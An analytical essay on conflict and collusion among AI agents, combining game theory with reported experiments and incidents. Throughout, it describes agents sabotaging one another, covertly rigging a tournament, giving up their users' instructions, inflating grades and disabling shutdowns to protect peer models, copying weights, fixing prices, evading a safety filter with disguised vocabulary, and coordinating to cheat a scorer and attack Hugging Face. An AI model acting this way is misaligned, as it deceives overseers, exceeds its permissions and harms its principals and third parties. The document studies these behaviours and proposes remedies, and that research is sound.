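### One mistake between two retaliators

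A single mistake can start this loop between two agents that play tit for tat. In the table, A defects by accident in round 2, and the payoffs are those from the prisoner's dilemma over computing time.

| Round | A | B | A's points | B's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cooperates | cooperates | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | defects by mistake | cooperates | 5 | 0 |
| 3 | cooperates | defects | 0 | 5 |
| 4 | defects | cooperates | 5 | 0 |
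| 5 | cooperates | defects | 0 | 5 |

B retaliates in round 3, A retaliates in round 4, and they keep alternating until one of them makes another mistake. Meanwhile, each averages 2.5 points per round instead of 3.

A second mistake may restore cooperation if an agent that was about to defect cooperates instead, but it leaves both agents defecting if one that was about to cooperate defects. If each agent has the same small chance of making the wrong move in every round, then over a long game the four possible combinations of moves become equally common, so each agent averages (3 + 0 + 5 + 1) / 4 = 2.25 points per round. Rarer mistakes slow the decline to this average but don't change it.

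The loop can also start when nobody has defected. If B misreads A's cooperative move as a defection, B will retaliate, and A will see an unprovoked attack. Each agent will then believe the other started the fight.

*Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2025) models repeated conflict in which each side observes the other's actions imperfectly. In its models, public misperceptions eventually lead to cooperation, while private ones can lead to lasting conflict. When the sides have limited memory, conflict comes and goes in cycles. If this carries over to AI agents, a log of changes and errors that both can read should help, because one could then see what the other thought had happened. An agent that loses track of earlier events during a long task might repeat the same fight several times.

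### How much to forgive

An agent can break a cycle of retaliation by cooperating after some defections. Generous tit for tat always cooperates after its partner cooperates, and cooperates with probability *g* after its partner defects. Fights last a long time if *g* is too low, but a selfish partner can profit from defecting if *g* is too high.

In the prisoner's dilemma, two temptations limit how forgiving an agent can be:

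- **Defecting once:** A partner that defects against a cooperator gets 5 points instead of 3, a gain of 2. If it then returns to cooperating, it faces retaliation with probability 1 − *g*, which costs it 3 points (0 instead of 3). The defection doesn't pay as long as 3(1 − *g*) is at least 2, so *g* can be at most 1/3.
- **Defecting every time:** A partner that always defects gets 5 points when the agent forgives it and 1 when it doesn't, for an average of 1 + 4*g*. This is no better than the 3 points from steady cooperation as long as *g* is at most 1/2.

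The agent has to meet both conditions, so it can forgive at most a third of defections. The standard formula gives the same answer for any prisoner's dilemma. Let *T* be the payoff for defecting against a cooperator, *R* the payoff for mutual cooperation, *P* the payoff for mutual defection, and *S* the payoff for cooperating with a defector. Then

*g* = the smaller of 1 − (*T* − *R*) / (*R* − *S*) and (*R* − *P*) / (*T* − *P*).

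With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the two values are 1 − 2/3 = 1/3 and 2/4 = 1/2.

Forgiving a third of defections repairs most of the damage from mistakes. After a mistake, the agent whose turn it is to retaliate has a one-in-three chance of forgiving instead, which ends the fight, so on average only two retaliations follow. If each agent makes the wrong move 1% of the time, two agents that forgive this often average about 2.97 points a round over a long game, compared with 2.25 for two that never forgive.

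Generosity loses points when the partner really is hostile. Against an agent that always defects, generous tit for tat averages 0.67 points a round, while ordinary tit for tat soon settles at 1. Spite also reduces how often an agent can safely forgive. A partner with a goodwill weight of −0.2 values a single defection at 2.6 points instead of 2, because it also values the other agent's loss of 3 points. It values the loss from retaliation at 3.4 points, so the largest share of defections that the other agent can safely forgive falls from 33% to about 24%. If the partner cares only about its lead, with a weight of −1, that share is zero.

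Real work rarely fits these calculations exactly. An agent seldom knows the payoffs, and it can't dismiss a deleted database as one bad round. It also has options that tit for tat lacks, such as asking why its work disappeared.

### Three agents and one backend

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* describes an experiment in which agents fell into this loop and sometimes escaped it. Each episode involved three copies of one Claude model, each working on its own virtual machine (a computer simulated in software). A fourth machine held a Python backend (the part of an application that runs on a server). The researchers told one agent to migrate the backend to Rust, another to Go and the third to TypeScript. At first, the agents did not know about each other. The researchers ran 120 four-hour episodes for each model.

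Every agent could follow its instructions perfectly and still ruin the others' work. All the models quickly assumed that someone was obstructing them on purpose, when the other agents were only trying to complete their own migrations.

The agents then gave each other better reasons for suspicion. They disabled each other's accounts, wrote programs that kept shutting down the others' work, and disguised their own code as something harmless or as another agent's. Disguising code as another agent's is especially harmful in a conflict among three parties, because it can lead an agent to retaliate against the wrong one.

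An agent could also attack without much sign of malice. One agent on Mythos Preview considered taking away the others' access, which it described as "very aggressive, potentially harmful to real colleagues". It weighed this against an endless fight that would make the backend unusable. Stated reasons are weak evidence about motives, but these fit an agent trying to finish its job better than one that wants to hurt its rivals.

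Anthropic sorted the episodes into four outcomes:

- **Force:** one agent ended the conflict by locking the others out.
- **Passivity:** all but one of the agents refused to take any further part.
- **Truce:** all the agents agreed to a resolution, either by standing down or in some other way.
- **Not settled:** the conflict was still going after four hours.

The outcome depended heavily on the model. Most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or, in dozens of cases, were never settled. Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 mostly settled within two hours. Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of its episodes, or about 118 out of 120.

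That figure makes Mythos 5 look more peaceful than it was. In some episodes with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one agent first won by force, then undid what it had done and agreed to a truce. Anthropic observes that more capable models can act forcefully more quickly and aren't necessarily better at coordinating. The locked-out agents may also have had little choice but to accept whatever terms they could get, since they had already lost their access.

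The experiment was also limited to Claude models, and the three agents in each episode were identical. Copies may find it easier to make peace, because each can guess how the others reason, or harder, because all three may escalate at once. Anthropic didn't test how a Claude agent would treat an agent from a competing developer, or whether a visible model name would make the Claude agent slower to give up its suspicions.

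The researchers also made the conflict unavoidable. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026), a commentary on the experiment, points out that they assigned contradictory tasks and gave the agents full control of the machine, two conditions that rarely occur together in normal use. It also notes that Anthropic published no formal paper or code. The 98% therefore measures how often Mythos 5 settled this one conflict, and doesn't show how often agents fight elsewhere or how often they would make peace if they did.

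At least one similar fight has happened by accident. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes a set of Mythos 5 agents working on mathematics problems. A software fault sometimes started several agents in the same folder, with shared files and a common limit on their use of an online service. Many of them shut down agents they shared resources with and tried to avoid being shut down themselves, for example by creating decoys. Nobody had given these agents contradictory tasks, and Anthropic's account doesn't mention a truce. Anthropic found no other such case while monitoring its own use of the model, so these fights seem to be very rare.

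Some agents also wrongly concluded that a safety filter was scanning their reasoning for forbidden keywords and shutting down their work, so they began to use what they called a "disguised vocabulary". An agent that wrongly blames a safety measure for its trouble may start to evade that measure, which could be worse than a quarrel with another agent.

### What came before the truces

In many of the episodes that ended well, the agents realised that the others had conflicting instructions and were not hostile. They wrote apologies in files or in the notes on their code changes, removed their malicious code, explained the conflict, and asked for a human to step in. An agent on Opus 4.8 wrote that its peers had "behaved with integrity" and that it had behaved badly by hiding a program.

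Anthropic didn't add or remove these steps one at a time, so it is impossible to tell which of them ended the fighting. An agent that had already decided to stop fighting might apologise simply because that is what people do. But there are reasons to think some steps matter more than others.

Recognising a conflict does not by itself stop an agent from interfering. *ClashBench* (2026) tested agents that needed a resource that another task was already using. When an agent explicitly recognised the conflict, it deliberately interfered with the other task in 68.5% of runs, compared with 36.1% when it didn't. Of the agents that interfered after mentioning the conflict, 97.9% acted on their own and 0.9% waited for the user.

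This doesn't mean that recognising a conflict causes an agent to interfere, because an agent planning to push another task aside has more reason to mention that task. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that agents interfere mainly because they haven't noticed anyone else. Some agents also seemed to find interference easier to justify when they thought they could undo it later.

The agents that made peace in Anthropic's experiment had understood why the others were in the way. If agent A thinks B is attacking it, A will expect further attacks whatever A does, but if A thinks B is following a user's instructions, A can expect B to stop once somebody changes those instructions. Anthropic suspects that whether a model considers the other agents' goals explains much of the difference between models, and attributes the worst escalation by Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 to their repeated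 failure to do so.

An apology is weaker evidence of a change, because apologising takes no effort. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026) studied pairs that made risky decisions together. The agents moved toward their partners' positions about as much as people did, but showed little of the mutual adjustment found in human pairs. How much responsibility an agent said it bore also had little to do with how much it compromised. Although the task was different and taking responsibility isn't quite the same as apologising, this suggests that an agent shouldn't become less cautious merely because another agent has apologised.

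Removing malicious code or restoring another agent's access is more convincing than promising to cooperate, because it gives up an advantage and the other agents can check that their programs keep running. In the prisoner's dilemma, the equivalent is actually cooperating in the next round. An agent that cleans up first also gives an unforgiving partner, such as one that plays tit for tat, a cooperative move to copy.

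Of these steps, only calling a human can remove the underlying conflict. The backend can't end up in three languages at once, so even three agents with perfect goodwill toward one another can't satisfy all three instructions. Someone has to change or withdraw at least two of them.

Whether an agent will ask for help depends a lot on the model. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) examined when language models made a decision themselves and when they passed it on. The confidence they needed before acting differed by 38 percentage points between GPT-5-nano and GPT-5-mini, and by 25 points between a small and a large version of Qwen3.5. Neither a model's size nor its design predicted this threshold. Models made nearly the best possible choices when the researchers let them reason at length and described the drawbacks of each option. The tests covered only simple yes-or-no predictions, but they suggest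 that a developer shouldn't assume an agent will call for help merely because a related model does.

### Tournaments and the users who lost

In several episodes, agents on Mythos 5 settled the conflict without waiting for a human. They proposed a tournament, built the backend in each language, compared the versions' performance, and kept the winner. The Go and TypeScript agents accepted that they had lost, handed the codebase to the Rust agent, and stopped following their own users' instructions.

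The contest was less neutral than it looked, because the Rust agent hid its reason for proposing it. In its private reasoning, the agent thought Rust would probably win on performance and called the proposal "self-serving but genuinely principled". It looked for measures that would favor Rust but seem fair to the others, and in one note it reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping".

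It is a little surprising that the other agents agreed to a criterion that favored Rust. Suppose each agent has a one-in-three chance of winning if they keep fighting, and fighting sets all of them back. A fair tournament gives them the same odds without the setback, so all three should prefer it. If the criterion gives Rust an 80% chance and the others 10% each, the other two should agree only if they expect fighting to set them back a lot. They may have overlooked the bias, or they may have cared more about ending the conflict than about completing their tasks.

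*The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* argues that the delegation failed even though the truce succeeded, because two of the three users lost what they had asked for without having a say. For example, the user who wanted TypeScript might have chosen it because her staff already know the language. A performance test wouldn't measure that, and her agent had no authority to give up TypeScript.

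In defence of the tournament, at least two users were going to be disappointed whatever happened. A human manager would also have had to pick one language, and might well have used a performance test to choose. A working Rust backend is probably better for everyone than a server that three agents keep breaking, and the users can still overrule the choice if the agents report it and keep the other versions.

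Whether a truce is good for the users depends on who made the decision and whether the users could change it. If agents stop fighting, repair the damage and report that their instructions conflict, the truce is a success even though nobody's migration is finished. If they hold a tournament and present the winner as a proposal, they may even save the users some work. But if they treat the result as final, they have replaced a visible conflict with a decision that two users may not learn about until much later. Anthropic's definition of a truce covers all of these cases, so the 98% for Mythos 5 can't be read as the share of episodes that ended well for the users.

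Training agents to be more agreeable might not solve this. Anderson argues in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that developers want agents that keep to their assigned goals when a group pulls them toward other goals, but that don't pursue their own so eagerly that they take extreme action. The agents that sabotaged one another were too eager. The agents that conceded the tournament were not, but they let an agreement with other AI systems override their users' instructions.

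## When AI systems side with each other against their instructions

Goodwill between agents can also defeat a shared mission, because agents may help each other in ways that harm their principals. Suppose one of the two programmers asks her agent to test the other agent's half of the software, and mentions that the other agent will be shut down if the code fails. The code fails, but her agent reports a pass because the other agent has been a good partner, and the customer receives broken software.

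In the games described earlier, an agent's points stood for what its principal wanted, so goodwill toward the other agent was also goodwill toward the other principal. But if an agent cares whether its partner keeps running, it values something neither principal asked for.

### Protecting another model from shutdown

Potter and colleagues (2026), in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, tested eight models: DeepSeek V3.1, GLM 4.7, GPT-5.2, Kimi K2.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro. Each model received a routine job that would lead to another AI agent being shut down or deleted if the model did it honestly. In some versions, the model graded the other agent's work, which was bad enough to fail. In others, it managed files on a server that was about to close, and the files included the other agent's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

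Dawn Song, the computer scientist who led the research, explains in Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) that the prompt never mentioned protecting the other agent, and that the model learned about its relationship with that agent from documents it read during the task.

All eight models sometimes protected the other agent anyway. They inflated its grades, disabled the shutdown process, followed the rules only when they expected someone to be watching, or copied its weights to another server. The highest rates reached 99%.

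The researchers also varied the relationship between the two agents, so the experiment tests the effect of goodwill. *Peer-Preservation in LLMs*, an independent replication, describes how the model could read a record of its past work with the other agent, summarised as a trust score out of 10. The score was 9.5 for a cooperative partner, 5.2 for a mixed one and 2.1 for an uncooperative one. Depending on the version, the model found this record in a company file, found it there and also read about it in its instructions, or retrieved it from a memory summary.

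Models protected cooperative partners more often, but they also protected partners they recognised as uncooperative. A partner's good record therefore increases the protection, but gratitude can't explain all of it.

The replication covered five of the eight models, with at least 50 runs for each combination of model, scenario and relationship. In most scenarios, the models again protected another AI more often when their relationship with it was better. The exact rates were less reliable, with those for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 within 10 percentage points of the original figures but some for Gemini 3 Flash more than 20 points off. Potter and colleagues also got different results from their published ones when they re-ran Gemini 3 Flash in their own unchanged set-up. The replicators suspect that Google had changed something behind its API. A rate measured for one of these models may therefore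 go out of date without any announcement.

The presence of another agent can also change how a model responds to its own shutdown. In *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation*, Yang had four models make decisions that could lead to their own shutdown, with or without information about a peer. Adding that information raised GPT-4o's rate of self-preservation from 1% to 43%, and Gemini 3 Flash's from 2% to 83%. Goodwill toward the peer doesn't obviously explain these increases, since the models were protecting themselves.

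### Why a model might protect its peer

An agent's good record could affect its grade without any goodwill from the grader. If the agent's work has been reliable for months, a grader might reasonably treat one bad test result as a mistake. Such trust could explain some of the inflated grades, but not why a model would disable a shutdown process or move another model's weights.

Misunderstanding is also an unlikely explanation, at least for Kimi K2.5. Of the transcripts in which it misbehaved, 99% showed it recognising a conflict with its instructions and giving a reason to go ahead. (Another model classified these transcripts, and stated reasoning can misrepresent how a model reaches a decision.)

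Duke University's *I'm sorry Hal, I can't say that* (2026) offers two explanations. Models may have absorbed human ideas about loyalty and survival from their training text. Alternatively, they may apply their safety training, which teaches them not to cause harm, too broadly and treat deleting a working AI partner as harm. If either explanation is correct, models would also protect people.

The replication tested this by replacing the AI agent with a human employee who would lose their job if the model gave them a low score. Across four models, there was no significant difference in how much the models protected the human and the AI agent. This is good evidence against models protecting each other out of loyalty to AI systems as a group, but it can't distinguish between the two explanations from Duke.

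Comparing a model at different stages of training might distinguish between them. If safety training causes the protection, more of that training should produce more protection. The replicators tested OLMo-3-7B, a small model whose developer published versions from three successive stages of its later training. The combined rate of the four kinds of misbehaviour hardly changed across the three stages (16.3, 17.5, then 15.1). But the model copied weights less often (from 9.1 to 2.8) and more often behaved well only when watched (from 0.7 to 5.0).

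These results count slightly against safety training as the cause, although they come from a single small model. They also don't directly support the explanation that the behavior comes from human text. The replicators couldn't test the model before the first of these stages because it couldn't yet use tools.

In the Qwen3.5 family, smaller models tended to protect their peers more. The replicators suggest, as one possible reason, that smaller models generalise their safety training less well. If so, safety training restrains this behaviour rather than causing it.

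Some models also objected openly. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 in particular sometimes refused the task because they considered the shutdown unethical, and at times they treated the other agent as a sentient being. An open refusal does much less harm than a false grade, because the principal knows the job isn't done and can give it to someone else. Still, a company that relied on such a model to check other models would need to find a replacement.

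A model might also be role-playing, taking the scenario for a story about an AI that saves its friend and acting out the ending it expects. The prompt didn't ask for this, but the setup strongly hints at it, because a file gives a colleague's trust score and a low grade shuts that colleague down. The replication measured only how often models protected their peers, so it can't rule out role-play.

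The settings may also partly explain the results. Giving models more room to reason made Gemini 3 Flash protect its peers more, made Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.2 protect them less, and had no consistent effect on Kimi K3. The smallest Qwen model read the record of the relationship in about 46% of runs, and in about 99% after the replicators added a one-sentence reminder. The difference between good and bad partners is harder to dismiss, because the task was the same in both cases and two teams found the difference. However, both teams used the same scenarios, so any flaw in the scenarios would affect both sets of results.

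### Whether models treat humans as the out-group

Friendliness between agents would be a much more serious problem if AI systems came to see one another as their in-group and people as the out-group. The evidence that they do is mixed. The conformity experiments suggest that models trust other AI systems' answers a little more than people's, but in the replication, models protected a human's job about as much as an AI agent's existence.

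These findings are compatible, since an agent can trust one group's answers more without caring more about that group. But the models in the replication never had to choose between the human and the AI agent. A model might protect each equally often when it sees them separately but still favor one when it can save only one.

Equal protection for programs and employees is also only partly reassuring. The replicators ask whether models attribute too much moral standing to other agents. Inflated grades mislead a manager who asked for honest ones, whether the grades are for a program or an employee.

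### Sellers that stop competing

Agents can also side with each other for purely selfish reasons. Anthropic put three to eight agents in a Bertrand game, in which sellers of the same product each set a price and customers buy from the cheapest. All the agents paid the same wholesale price, and each tried to maximise its own profit.

When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately. In the first round, one agent pointed out that the wholesale price was 10 for everyone and that "a price war just burns everyone's margin". By the third round, they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. When Anthropic removed all direct communication, the agents still matched one another's prices to the penny by watching a public board of listings.

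Sellers don't need goodwill toward each other to keep prices high. Suppose five sellers each pay 10 for a product and charge 15, and 100 customers divide evenly between them. Each seller earns 100 per round. A seller that drops its price by a cent gets all 100 customers and earns 499, a gain of 399. If the others respond by selling at cost for the rest of the game, that seller loses 100 in every later round, so the price cut pays off only if fewer than four rounds remain after it.

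The gain disappears after about two rounds with three sellers and about seven with eight. A larger group is therefore harder to hold together, but an agent that cares only about its own profit can still prefer a stable high price in a long game.

Matching prices alone are weak evidence of collusion, since sellers with the same costs would also reach the same price, close to 10, if they competed fiercely. Anthropic calls the silent version collusion too, but its account doesn't include the prices the agents reached, so the version with explicit agreements is a much clearer case.

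This differs from protecting a peer because the agents were following their instructions to maximise profit. Customers bore the cost. The sellers' owners might even be pleased with the result, unless a competition authority noticed it.

Training an agent to be tough on competitors doesn't necessarily stop it from colluding with them. Anderson describes how Claude behaved in Vending Bench Arena, a simulated market in which agents run competing businesses, after Anthropic trained it to resist adversarial agents. Claude lied, threatened rivals and refused to pay refunds, but it also formed illegal cartels. Anthropic attributed this behaviour partly to that training and partly to training on business tasks. When it left out both for Opus 4.8, the behaviour disappeared. Claude threatened its rivals and colluded with them in the same market, which suggests that neither behaviour came from a fixed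 attitude toward them.

### The group that attacked Hugging Face

The largest known case of agents siding with each other began in July 2026, when OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents cybersecurity problems to solve. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 found a way to leave messages in a shared system. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

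Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed how the agents behaved. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a research nonprofit, and Greenblatt for Redwood Research. Many of the agents were working on problems that were unintentionally impossible to solve. They looked for ways to cheat, noticed other agents doing the same, and began working together to fool the program that would score them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that program worked.

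Nobody had told these agents to cooperate, and most had different problems to solve. The first message on the main board was a request for help. About ten hours later, a new agent arrived with the same problem as the agent that had asked for help and a much larger budget, so the older agent gave it its notes. The new agent became a coordinator. While it was active, it sent about 10% of all the assignments on the board, and other agents delegated parts of their assignments.

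The agents also developed rules for shared work that let an agent own a file, put a hold on it, or veto another's plan. In one case, a file disappeared and its owner didn't respond. Another agent had a copy but hesitated to break the rule that only the owner could replace the file. It looked up what the group had done before, announced a countdown, and uploaded its copy only after nobody had objected. The owner later thanked it. Other agents followed the rules less carefully. One gave its peers about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan and went ahead when nobody answered.

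This is in some ways better teamwork than in the shared-codebase experiments, but it served the group and not OpenAI. One agent had gained access to an outside cloud service and reasoned that it could explore the service because the board hadn't prohibited it. Another considered emailing a researcher for access to a dataset, worried that this might be manipulative, and asked the board to approve or veto the idea. Wijk and colleagues count this as a case where ethical concerns held the agents back. So the group could restrain its members as well as encourage them, but both agents looked to their peers for permission.

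### Why so many agents joined

Most of the agents that joined the attack expected it to help with their own problems. Wijk and colleagues had AI agents analyse the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and recorded every motive each joining agent expressed.

| Motive for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scoring program, or access to it | 97 |
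| Solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the software that the agent had to break into | 25 |
| Helping peers or the group | 21 |

The investigators didn't have time to check these classifications in detail. But if they are roughly right, only about a fifth of the agents mentioned helping others, while nearly all wanted something that could raise their own scores. Goodwill is not needed to explain why agents with a common interest worked together.

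The agents may also have been influenced by each other's example. Anderson describes an agent that decided to continue the attack because its peers were doing it. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for some hours before the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but this rarely stopped them. One agent refused after concluding that another agent's activity was malicious. Another continued the attack but held back from rebooting or deleting Hugging Face's machines. Anderson found no evidence that any agent tried to report the group or stop it.

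These agents weren't a fair sample of AI systems. Anderson points out that an agent would probably have found the board only if it was already looking for a way to cheat. OpenAI had also turned off its monitoring systems for these tests and used models that were less likely to refuse hacking tasks. The incident shows how such agents can behave once they find each other, but not how often ordinary agents would form a group.

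There is also little sign that the agents were hostile to people, though Hugging Face still suffered the attack. Many agents wanted to falsify the records of their own actions, but in every explanation Wijk and colleagues saw, the agent wanted to fool the scoring program rather than a human.

### Agents that gave up their own chances

Better evidence of goodwill comes from agents that helped the group at the risk of their own tasks. Some volunteered for experiments that were likely to end their runs or make their own problems unsolvable, so that others could learn from the result. Agents also often shared discoveries that didn't improve their own scores, and the investigators noticed no free-riding and only a few explicit trades.

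Coordinators appointed recruiters to find volunteers, preferably agents that had little budget left. One agent agreed to take part and then tried to delay by two hours. A recruiter pressed it to keep its word, arguing that it had nothing to lose and that the result could save hundreds of others. The agent wrote in its reasoning that its "gut says don't throw away" the remaining budget, but it decided that fairness and the benefit to the group mattered more. The investigators couldn't confirm that it went through with the experiment. Another agent, which still had a very large budget, gave in after others urged it to go ahead. It reasoned that its prospects might already be close to zero.

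In Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026), Andrew Hall, a researcher at Anthropic, singles out this "rational sacrifice" as one of the most striking parts of the investigation. The goodwill weight shows that the sacrifice required little goodwill. Suppose an agent thinks it has a 5% chance of passing its own test, and that its sacrifice would raise the chances of 300 others by one percentage point each. That adds three expected passes in total, so the agent should volunteer if its goodwill weight for each of the others is above 0.05 / 3, or about 0.017. If its own chance were 50%, the weight would have to be above 0.17. An agent that is certain to fail gives up nothing, so any weight above zero is enough.

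Many of the volunteers thought they were close to this last case. They had already seen an answer obtained by cheating, and believed that the scoring program would find this in their records and fail them. But OpenAI hadn't set up such a check. According to Wijk and colleagues, the volunteers could have got a perfect score by submitting the answer they already had. So they may have given up much more than they thought, but their choices have to be judged by what they believed at the time.

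Agents could be less generous when they thought they had more to lose. One agent was the first to suggest an experiment in which an agent would leave behind a program that reported how its work was scored, and this led several others to try it. As its deadline approached, the agent that made the suggestion prepared a more ambitious version, decided that the risk to its task outweighed the small benefit, and deleted the program minutes before finishing. This is more consistent with caring a little about other agents than with being unconditionally loyal to them.

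### What may have taught agents to defer to a group

In i24NEWS's *AI agents are learning to work together* (2026), Tel Aviv University sociologist Or Rubin proposes three explanations for these sacrifices and stresses that all three are hypotheses. Developers train models to be agreeable, which may make them give in to repeated pressure. Models also learn from human writing, which is full of cooperation and self-sacrifice. And some training rewards agents for what their group achieves, so an agent may learn to accept a loss if the group gains.

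Pressure can't be the whole explanation. It fits the agent that tried to delay, but other agents helped without much urging. One set up a program to send information to its peers after its own run ended, noting that it would never see the result and that sending the information would be altruistic. Asking some agents once and others repeatedly could test the role of pressure.

Training on group rewards could produce sacrifice in agents that have no concept of altruism. *Reward sacrifice generalizes from cooperative multi agent* argues that if a developer trains each agent on the group's total reward, raising that total is each agent's best strategy. An agent trained this way might keep treating the group's success as its own even where nobody rewards it for doing so.

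According to Anderson, OpenAI believes its agents learned to defer to other agents partly because it had trained them to work under an orchestrator. The agent that tried to delay had earlier reasoned that "We should obey collective", so it seems to have treated its peers as if they had authority over it.

A case involving another developer makes it harder to tell how general the problem is. Anderson reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found copies of Claude Mythos 5 using public code repositories to coordinate across separate tests. He considers this less serious than the OpenAI case, and thinks Anthropic's training is probably similar to OpenAI's. If that training explains most of the behaviour in both companies' models, developers could change the behaviour by changing the training. Anderson would be more worried if agents had learned to seek each other out as a generally useful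 strategy.

### Using AI systems to check each other

Friendliness between agents matters most when one agent's job is to check another. The investigation of the Hugging Face attack depended on such checks, because there was far too much material for three people to read. Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. Mother Jones reports that the investigators noticed no specific cases of the model lying in its analysis, but weren't confident they would have detected any.

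Anderson recommends that a monitor always run on a different model from the agents it watches, ideally one from another family. This should help when copies of one model fail in the same way. It may do less to stop a monitor from protecting the agents. The models in the replication protected human employees about as much as AI agents, so their protection doesn't seem to depend on being the same kind of system.

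To address that problem, a developer could try withholding information from the monitor. In Potter and colleagues' experiment, the models protected their partners more after reading a record of good cooperation, and the models also knew what a failing grade would lead to. The programmer in the opening example could ask her agent to test the code without telling it who wrote the code, how helpful the author had been, or what would happen if the tests failed.

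## Rules that make cooperation possible without goodwill

Two agents that don't care about each other will still cooperate if the rules set a penalty for defecting that outweighs the gain. Hostility raises the penalty needed, but it rarely makes cooperation impossible. Rules also avoid a danger of goodwill, which can lead agents to protect each other in ways that harm their principals.

### How large a penalty has to be

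In the prisoner's dilemma over computing time, an agent that defects against a cooperator gets 5 points instead of 3, and its partner gets 0 instead of 3. For an agent with goodwill weight *a*, cooperating is worth 3 + 3*a*, and defecting is worth 5 minus the penalty. The penalty therefore has to exceed

2 − 3*a*.

Cooperating with a cooperative partner is the better choice for an indifferent agent only if the penalty for defecting exceeds 2 points. The threshold is 2.6 for an agent with slight spite (*a* = −0.2) and 1.4 for one with slight goodwill (*a* = 0.2). For any *a* above −1, a penalty this large also makes cooperating the better choice against a defector, so the agent doesn't need to trust its partner.

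These figures apply when every defection is detected. If only half are detected, the penalties must be twice as large (4, 5.2 and 2.8).

A spiteful agent minds a penalty more if it pays it to its partner as compensation, because the payment makes the partner better off. The threshold then becomes (2 − 3*a*) / (1 − *a*). If the customer instead punishes both programmers whenever the two halves of the software don't work together, a spiteful agent that defects gets satisfaction from its partner's punishment, and the threshold becomes (2 − 3*a*) / (1 + *a*).

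| Goodwill weight | Fine on the defector | Compensation paid to the partner | Same penalty for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 3.5 | 2.3 | 7 |
| −0.2 | 2.6 | 2.2 | 3.3 |
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.2 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 1.2 |

A developer who suspects that agents are hostile to each other can deter offences with the smallest penalty by making the offender compensate its partner. A penalty shared by both agents would have to be the largest. But compensation gives the partner a reason to invent offences, so it requires a record of events that both sides accept.

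### Meeting again

Repeated play needs no outside authority, because the penalty is the loss of future cooperation. Suppose both agents cooperate until one defects, and then both defect forever. Steady cooperation is worth 3 + 3*a* a round. Defecting brings 5 points once and 1 + *a* in every later round. If δ (delta) is the chance that there will be another round, cooperation holds when δ is at least

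(2 − 3*a*) / (4 − *a*).

An indifferent agent needs at least a 50% chance of another round to keep cooperating. The minimum rises to 62% with slight spite and falls to 37% with slight goodwill. An agent that puts a weight of −1 on the other's payoff, and so cares only about its lead, would need a 100% chance of another round after every round. Strong goodwill makes the threat of retaliation not credible, because an agent with a weight above 1/4 does better by cooperating with a defector than by retaliating.

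*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared repeated play with three other rules in four games, including a prisoner's dilemma and a game in which three players contribute to a common pot. The players were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, a small Qwen3 model, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, matched in every combination. In the table, 0% is the payoff when everyone defects and 100% is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column comes from a simulation in which users gradually switch to the models that score best.

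| Rule | All six models equally common | After users switch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 59% | 99% |
| Reputation (the partner's own record) | 32% | not calculated |
| Reputation (also the records of its past partners) | 23% | not calculated |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Contract | 80% | 100% |

Without any rule, every model except GPT-4o nearly always defected. With repeated play, mediators or contracts, the models that cooperated tended to do so for selfish reasons, judging by their written reasoning. Competition between models also helped cooperation under these three rules, but without them it eliminated what little there was.

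Tewolde and colleagues told every agent to maximise its own points, so their results show how well rules work on indifferent agents. They didn't test agents that wanted to harm their partners. By the formula above, their 80% chance of another round would be enough to sustain cooperation in the computing-time game for weights down to about −0.55. But that assumes the agents calculate correctly, and even the indifferent models fell well short of full cooperation. GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen3 often defected in the first round of the harder games, when they had nothing to retaliate against.

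Cooperation through repeated play also breaks down when agents know which round is the last. Nobody can punish a defection in the last round, so a selfish agent defects then. Agents who expect this have nothing to lose by defecting in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. The two programmers' agents have this problem, because their job ends when the customer gets the software. But their principals may work together again, and could keep a record that outlasts the job.

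### Contracts and mediators

A contract changes the payoffs before anyone plays. In the computing-time game, for example, the two programmers could agree that if one's agent defects while the other's cooperates, the defector's programmer gives the other 2.5 points. This is enough to deter any agent with a weight above −1 from defecting on a cooperator.

A hostile agent would also have reason to sign. An agent with *a* = −0.2 values the result at 0.8 without the contract, when both agents defect, and at 2.4 with it, when both cooperate. It may hold out for better terms first, as spiteful agents do in any bargain, but it still prefers this contract to none.

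The agents have to accept the contract jointly. Tewolde and colleagues cite a proof by the economists Jackson and Wilkie that one-sided promises of payment don't produce cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. In their own experiment, each agent drafted a contract, the agents voted on the drafts, and the winning draft took effect only if everyone accepted it. In the prisoner's dilemma, 81% of the drafts made cooperating at least as good as defecting, whatever the other player did. One good draft was often enough for the whole group.

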